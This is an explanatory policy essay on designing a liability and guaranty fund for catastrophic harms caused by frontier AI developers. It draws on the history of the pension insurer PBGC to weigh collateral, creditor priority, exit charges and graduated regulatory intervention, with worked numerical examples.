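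The definitions leave other gaps. The suggested threshold for a frontier developer is a training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, so a company that built a dangerous model with less computing power would escape strict liability. Only property damage counts toward the economic threshold, so an outage that cost businesses $10 billion in lost sales without damaging property would qualify only if it disrupted critical infrastructure.

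Deaths, however, can add up over 12 months. If a developer's chatbots caused two deaths a week, the total would pass 100 within a year. A fund designed for sudden disasters would then have to handle many separate, disputed cases.

The bill doesn't require developers to have insurance or set up a fund, so it would create much larger debts without ensuring that anyone could pay them. A guaranty fund would fill that gap. But if one state adopted this bill and another adopted the Illinois proposal to shield developers, developers could owe damages for the same disaster in the first state but not the second. The fund would then compensate some victims and not others, depending on where they lived.

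Trout and colleagues suggest that strict liability for certain catastrophes would also make the risk easier to insure, because insurers could focus on the technology instead of guessing how courts will rule. They raise the possibility of making one party exclusively liable, so that victims and insurers know who has to pay. The model bill partly does this by exempting businesses that merely use a frontier model, but victims could still sue them under other laws.

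### What counts as a covered event?

A fund also needs its own definition of the losses it covers. Merck's dispute with its insurers over the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack shows how a vague definition can delay payment. The attack was aimed at Ukraine but spread to companies around the world, and in February 2018 the American and British governments blamed the Russian military. Merck's insurers relied on a war exclusion, but they had written it with conventional wars in mind, and two New Jersey courts sided with Merck. The company did not reach a settlement until more than six years after the attack. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has told its insurers to exclude major state-backed attacks explicitly from standalone cyber policies.

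An AI fund could easily face the same dispute. Trout and colleagues note that in November 2025 Anthropic reportedly caught Chinese state-backed hackers using Claude to automate 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. If a similar campaign damaged a power grid, an exclusion for acts of war might leave the victims with nothing.

It would be safer to define a covered event by the damage and the model's part in it, because victims can document these more easily than an attacker's identity or motives. The nuclear scheme excludes acts of war, so copying it would make coverage depend on who attacked and why. Members could fairly object to covering acts of war, since a real war could do more damage than any fund could pay for.

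The fund would also need a rule for counting events. Suppose a defect in one model costs 1,000 companies $10 million each, and the developer must pay the first $500 million of each event. If the losses count as one event, the developer pays $500 million and the pool pays $9.5 billion. If each company's loss counts as a separate event, none reaches $500 million, so the developer owes the full $10 billion. Trout and colleagues recommend that AI insurance policies specify what links losses into a single event.

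CSIS would have an official decide whether a catastrophe qualifies, which could be much faster than a lawsuit. But officials can be reluctant to decide that one does. Under the nuclear scheme, operators give up most of their legal defences if the federal regulator declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and the regulator decided that Three Mile Island didn't qualify. The Treasury has never certified an act of terrorism under the 2002 programme, not even the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013.

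## Which rules would keep an AI fund from repeating the pension failures?

Most of the ways companies ran up debts at PBGC have a counterpart in AI. A developer could leave its debts to the fund in bankruptcy, sell a risky subsidiary just before it fails, or expand quickly while running out of money. A fund could have a rule against each of these, but most of the rules would make AI more expensive to build or new companies harder to start.

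### Getting paid in a bankruptcy

PBGC has recovered only about 15% of its claims on failed employers, largely because it shares what is left with other unsecured creditors. An AI fund could ask each member to pledge collateral in advance, such as government bonds held by an independent trustee. Congress could also require bankruptcy courts to pay the fund before suppliers and bondholders.

In an earlier example, a developer failed with $100 billion in assets, owing $100 billion to victims and $300 billion to suppliers. Either rule would cut the fund's bill:

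| Rule | Victims get from the developer | Fund pays |
|---|---|---|
| No collateral and no special rank | $25 billion | $75 billion |
| $20 billion of collateral | $37 billion | $63 billion |
| High rank | $100 billion | Nothing |

Giving the fund's claim a high rank moves the loss to suppliers and lenders. Feldman and Phaup, who considered this for PBGC, saw an advantage in it because lenders can restrain a company that takes too many risks, and PBGC could tell from their interest rates which companies were risky. But lenders could also demand collateral, which would put them ahead of the fund again, or refuse to lend to companies in trouble.

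Brown adds that even high-priority creditors often lose money. Between 1981 and 2000, holders of senior secured bonds, which have both high priority and collateral, recovered only slightly more than half of what defaulting companies owed them.

Some of an AI developer's suppliers would also be members of the fund. Google, for example, sells computing power to Anthropic. If Anthropic failed, ranking the fund's claim high among creditors would cost Google money as a supplier but save it money as a member, while a supplier outside the fund would only lose money.

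Collateral is more reliable than rank among creditors, but it ties up money. If government bonds pay 4% and a developer could earn 12% by investing in its own business, $5 billion of collateral costs it $400 million a year. Trout criticises a similar rule that companies must hold a minimum amount of assets, because having to close when assets fall below a set level brings a company closer to closing.

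If the fund demanded collateral from developers already in financial trouble, safety could suffer too, because studies that Trout cites found that companies in financial distress had less safe products or more workplace injuries. It would be better for developers to build up collateral while they are doing well.

### Parents and buyers

International Harvester got rid of a pension debt by selling its steel mill to a company that couldn't pay it. A large technology company could do something similar by putting its most dangerous AI work in a subsidiary with little money.

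The Future of Life Institute's model bill would partly prevent this. It counts a parent or affiliate as a frontier developer if it has day-to-day managerial authority over how the company develops, trains, tests or releases its models. The bill exempts passive investors, lenders and individual board members.

This test differs from the American pension rule, which generally applies to companies that own at least 80% of the employer. An investor with 30% of the shares would be liable under the bill if it decided which models to release. But a parent that owned the whole company might escape liability by leaving those decisions to the subsidiary's managers, which would give parents a reason not to supervise safety. A fund could avoid this by making a parent liable if it either controlled the work or owned more than a set share of the company. Some investors would then put less money into AI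 developers or demand a higher return.

The bill's "chain of development" also makes companies liable if they helped to build the model, including by fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular purpose). A developer that pays the victims can seek contributions from the others. A fund with an exhaustion threshold should pay only after every liable developer has run out of money. Otherwise, a company that built a model with a rich partner could go bankrupt and leave the fund to compensate the victims while the partner paid nothing.

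The bill is less clear about someone who buys a model. The seller would still be liable, because it trained the model, but it might have no money left when an accident happens. The buyer might not count as a frontier developer if it had never done a large training run. A fund could treat buyers as members and keep sellers liable for five years, as Congress did with pension debts in 1986.

A buyer shouldn't always have to take on all of a failed developer's debts, though. If the developer's models are worth $15 billion and it owes the fund $40 billion, nobody will buy them with the debt attached, and the fund will get nothing. The fund would do better to let the models be sold free of debt and collect the $15 billion. Making buyers liable is more useful when a company sells its models for less than they're worth, or sells them before anyone has made a claim.

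### Payouts as loans

United Airlines became profitable after PBGC took over its pensions, but it never had to take them back. An AI fund could avoid this by treating its payments to victims as a loan to the developer, as Friedman suggests for payouts made before a developer fails. Suppose the fund pays $40 billion and the developer survives with yearly revenue of $30 billion. Repaying the loan with 10% of revenue each year would take the developer more than 13 years, even without interest.

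The fund would have a better chance of collecting from a developer that needed something from it. Ippolito describes how a company called Facet wanted to hand its pension plan to PBGC and set up a replacement. PBGC objected until Facet agreed to pay nearly all of the $21 million shortfall. An AI fund could refuse to cover a developer's new models until the developer had started to repay.

The main objection is that a large debt can make a company reckless. If nearly all of a developer's future profits will go to the fund, its owners have little to lose from another gamble. The other members would also be lending to a competitor. They might want it to rush out new models so it can repay quickly, or they might try to use the debt to hold it back. A public body would manage the loan more safely than the members.

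### Who sets the contributions, and from what figures?

Congress has been slow to raise PBGC's premiums. PBGC waited four years for the increase from $2.60 to $8.50 a person, and the delay cost it more than $500 million, according to Feldman and Phaup.

The federal budget also made the problem look smaller. From 1981 to 1991 PBGC collected more cash than it spent, which reduced the reported federal deficit by $2.2 billion, while PBGC's own deficit grew to $2.5 billion. The budget showed lawmakers the premiums coming in but not the pensions that PBGC would owe years later. It would be much more misleading for an AI fund that collected money for decades before its first claim, so the fund's money should stay outside the federal budget.

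An independent body could set the rates instead, as the FDIC does for banks. If members ran the fund themselves, each would help set its competitors' costs. Trout and colleagues say a developers' mutual would have to be independent enough of any single member to act as a real check on the industry. Trout would require the insurer to have a high financial rating, which would also give it a reason to resist developers' requests for lower premiums.

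An independent rate-setter can also set premiums too high. Feldman and Phaup warned that if PBGC's only duty was to balance its books, it could charge so much that employers would give up their pension plans. They wanted PBGC to have an explicit duty not to discourage plans that could cover their own costs. An AI fund would need a similar duty, since members might otherwise move their work abroad.

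Independence may not last, either. In 1996, when the FDIC's fund was full and premiums seemed unnecessary, Congress took away much of the agency's power to charge healthy banks. A formula written into law could protect against this by automatically raising contributions after a payout until members have refilled the fund. But nobody can foresee every situation, a drawback Feldman and Phaup noted about automatic rules in general. A formula that required $10 billion a year might be reasonable after an isolated accident and ruinous after one that had wiped out half the industry's revenue.

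Even a good rate-setter needs current figures. PBGC's information was often more than two years old, and AI companies change much faster than steelmakers. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, so a charge based on first-quarter revenue would have been less than a third of the right amount by the third quarter.

Members could report every quarter, and immediately after a large event such as the start of a new training run. They should also report how much they could pay after a disaster, rather than what they are worth in normal times. Bethlehem Steel's pension plan looked 84% funded partly because the official figure assumed that the company would stay in business. An AI developer should likewise report how much it could pay if a regulator had just shut down its most profitable model.

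The fund would have to decide which figures to publish. It could publish what each member could pay and hide only security weaknesses, whereas PBGC had to keep its best information about the riskiest plans secret. But publishing bad news might frighten a developer's lenders and customers and cause the failure the fund was trying to prevent.

### When a member gets into trouble

PBGC phases in its guarantee of new benefits to limit the cost when a company such as United raises pensions shortly before it goes bankrupt. In the early 1990s the George H. W. Bush administration proposed going further by not insuring any benefit increase in an underfunded plan. Feldman and Phaup describe a bill in Congress that would have stopped most underfunded plans from raising benefits unless the company backed the increase with collateral.

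An AI fund can't copy the first two rules, because those rules put the loss on the people the fund is supposed to protect. Steelworkers could at least bargain over their pensions, and their union could insist on wages instead. A hospital patient who dies in a power cut had no say in whether a struggling developer released a new model.

The restriction should therefore apply to the developer. A member that could no longer pay enough would need to provide more collateral before it released a more capable model or sold an existing one for riskier uses, such as controlling industrial equipment. It could keep serving its current customers. Its investors could put up the collateral if they believed in the new model, and their refusal would be a warning.

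The best objection to stopping a release is that a struggling developer may need the new model to recover. Without it, the company might fail, and a foreign rival with no such limit might take its customers. But a developer in this position has the least to lose from an accident, so the fund has good reason to be careful.

Limits on new models might come too late if nobody acted until the developer was nearly bankrupt. Trout points out that American insurance regulators step in gradually. As an insurer's capital falls below a series of thresholds, they interfere more and more in how it runs its business, and they can eventually take control. The same approach could work for AI developers. Suppose each member of a fund must be able to pay $20 billion:

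| What the developer could pay | What follows |
|---|---|
| Less than $20 billion | It reports every month and can't pay dividends or buy back shares |
| Less than $15 billion | It needs more collateral before it releases a more capable model |
| Less than $10 billion | A regulator can order it to raise money or find a buyer |
| Less than $5 billion | The regulator can take control |

Fixed thresholds would make it harder for regulators to put off acting. PBGC already had the power to end a weak company's plan early, but Feldman and Phaup explain that it was reluctant to use it. PBGC insured 65,000 plans and often didn't know how badly their sponsors were doing. It also worried that lenders and shareholders would take its action as a sign that the company was about to fail.

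An AI fund could watch five or six members much more closely than that. But the second worry would be worse, because news that a regulator had restricted one of the world's leading AI companies would spread within minutes. Regular public reporting would help a little, since investors would already know the company was weakening.

These thresholds measure only finances, so a developer with $200 billion in the bank could release a dangerous model without crossing any of them. The fund would also need the power to act when an outside verifier found a serious safety problem, however rich the company was.

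### Leaving and joining

Employers can avoid PBGC's premiums by closing their pension plans, and many healthy ones have done so. An AI fund could make membership a condition of selling access to a frontier model in the country, so that a developer could leave the fund only by giving up its customers there.

A member might still leave just after a large loss, when contributions are about to rise. Feldman and Phaup explain that higher premiums are a poor way to pay for past losses because companies won't keep paying for something that brings them no future benefit. They suggest a one-off charge on every insured company that doesn't depend on what the company does afterwards.

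An AI fund could charge every company that was a member on the day of the accident. If five members equally shared a $10 billion debt, each would owe $2 billion whether it stayed or left. Members should have to pay the full charge, unlike companies that leave multiemployer pension plans, which pay limited instalments.

An exit charge would also need to cover harm that hasn't happened yet. A developer could release a model's weights, leave the industry, and have no money when someone uses the model in an attack three years later. The Future of Life Institute's bill would keep developers liable for five years after such a release, so the fund could hold their collateral for the same period.

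Feldman and Phaup concede that many people would find a one-off charge unfair. Healthy companies that had competed for years against rivals with cheap insurance would then have to pay those rivals' debts. Companies that expected the charge might also leave before the next loss, or never join. A new AI company could avoid joining by keeping its training runs just below the size that makes membership compulsory.

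Strict entry rules could also protect the largest developers from competition. If every member had to provide $5 billion of collateral, a start-up with $1 billion couldn't join, and therefore couldn't legally sell a frontier model. Existing members would have no reason to object. Trout suggests that compulsory insurance could scale with a developer's activity, which would help smaller companies, and warns against insurance requirements that would halt AI development because nobody could buy the cover.

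A small company can build a dangerous model, so it would be better to base the collateral on what a model can do than on the company's size. A start-up whose model couldn't help much with a cyberattack or a biological weapon would provide very little. One whose model could help substantially with both would have to find richer backers before releasing it, even though that would mean fewer competitors at the frontier. A public body should decide which companies can join the fund, since current members would benefit from keeping others out.

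### Collecting money before or after a loss

A fund that collects money in advance can pay victims quickly, and the company that causes the loss will already have contributed. But developers give up money they could have spent on their business, and the pool may take years to fill.

Retrospective assessments charge firms only after a loss, so the fund doesn't have to estimate the risk in advance. Feldman and Phaup thought they would be a mistake for pensions, because they do nothing to control losses until it is too late, and the prospect of an enormous bill could drive employers out of the system. In AI, the bill would also arrive when investors were nervous about the whole industry.

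A modest pool could pay the first claims, and assessments could cover the rest, with each member posting collateral to guarantee its share. The fund could borrow against future assessments if victims needed the money sooner. Catastrophe bonds like those AI Frontiers describes could replace part of the pool, though investors would charge much more than the expected loss.

### What if the failed developer was one of the careful ones?

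Most of these rules try to make the responsible developer pay everything it can. Friedman worries that this could bankrupt a company that was about to make an important safety discovery, and that its staff and models could end up with somebody worse.

The fund could reduce this danger by separating the company from its owners. United kept flying throughout its bankruptcy, and a developer could likewise keep operating while its shareholders lost everything and the fund received the shares in exchange for what it had paid victims. The safety researchers could keep working, and the fund could refuse to sell the company to a reckless buyer. Shareholders would still have as much to lose as under an ordinary exhaustion threshold.

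This wouldn't work perfectly. AI developers pay their staff partly in shares, so many of the best researchers might leave as soon as the shares became worthless. Founders who care more about their work than their wealth might also take more risks if they knew the company would survive.

Friedman also suggests keeping the exhaustion threshold but allowing exceptions in unusual cases, though it is difficult to decide who deserves one. Every frontier developer says its work is important for safety or national security, and the airlines' special treatment in the 2006 pension law shows how well an industry in trouble can lobby. Replacing the owners seems better than rescuing them, because nobody has to decide whether the company was good.

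### A $60 billion loss under two designs

Suppose five developers belong to a fund that holds $20 billion, and one of them causes a $60 billion loss. That developer can pay $20 billion, including its insurance, and the other four are solvent.

**A flat-levy fund that pays from the first dollar** has charged each of its five members $1 billion a year for four years, regardless of safety record. The fund pays the claims in place of the responsible developer and runs out after $20 billion. It then charges each member $8 billion to cover the remaining $40 billion. The responsible developer has paid $12 billion in total, the same as each of its rivals, and still has $12 billion of the $20 billion it could have paid.

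In **a layered fund with the rules above**, members have contributed according to risk, so the responsible developer has paid $6 billion into the pool and its four rivals $3.5 billion each. Every member has pledged $5 billion of collateral. After the accident, the developer pays its whole $20 billion, including its collateral, and the fund's high rank among creditors keeps others from taking the money first. The pool pays the next $20 billion. The four rivals pay the last $20 billion, or $5 billion each, and their collateral covers any that can't pay.

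| Who pays | Flat-levy fund | Layered fund |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible developer, before the accident | $4 billion | $6 billion |
| Responsible developer, after the accident | $8 billion | $20 billion |
| Four rivals, before the accident | $16 billion | $14 billion |
| Four rivals, after the accident | $32 billion | $20 billion |
| **Responsible developer's total** | **$12 billion** | **$26 billion** |
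| **Each rival's total** | **$12 billion** | **$8.5 billion** |

Victims get $60 billion in both cases if everyone pays. The flat-levy fund is more likely to fall short because it has no collateral. If the responsible developer lost its customers and went bankrupt before paying its $8 billion, its rivals would owe $10 billion each. The developer's $20 billion would go to its other creditors.

The layered fund also gives the developer more reason to prevent the accident. Suppose a $200 million precaution would cut the chance of the loss by one percentage point, a reduction worth $600 million to society. The precaution is worth $120 million to the developer in the flat-levy fund and $260 million in the layered one, counting the contributions that the accident would use up. It therefore justifies its cost to the developer only in the layered fund.

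The result depends on where the fund ranks among the developer's creditors. If the developer also owed its suppliers $60 billion, and the fund had collateral but no priority over other creditors, victims would get only about $12 billion of the developer's $20 billion. Each rival would then owe about $7 billion after the accident, which is more than the collateral it had pledged.

The rivals might get some of their money back. If the fund took the shares in the reorganised developer and sold them two years later for $10 billion, it could cut each rival's $5 billion bill to $2.5 billion.

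Developers would probably ask for a limit on what the industry could owe. If the law set it at $20 billion, similar to the layered schemes proposed for Congress, the pool alone would reach that limit. Taxpayers would pay the last $20 billion, and the rivals would owe nothing more after the accident unless the law required them to refill the pool.
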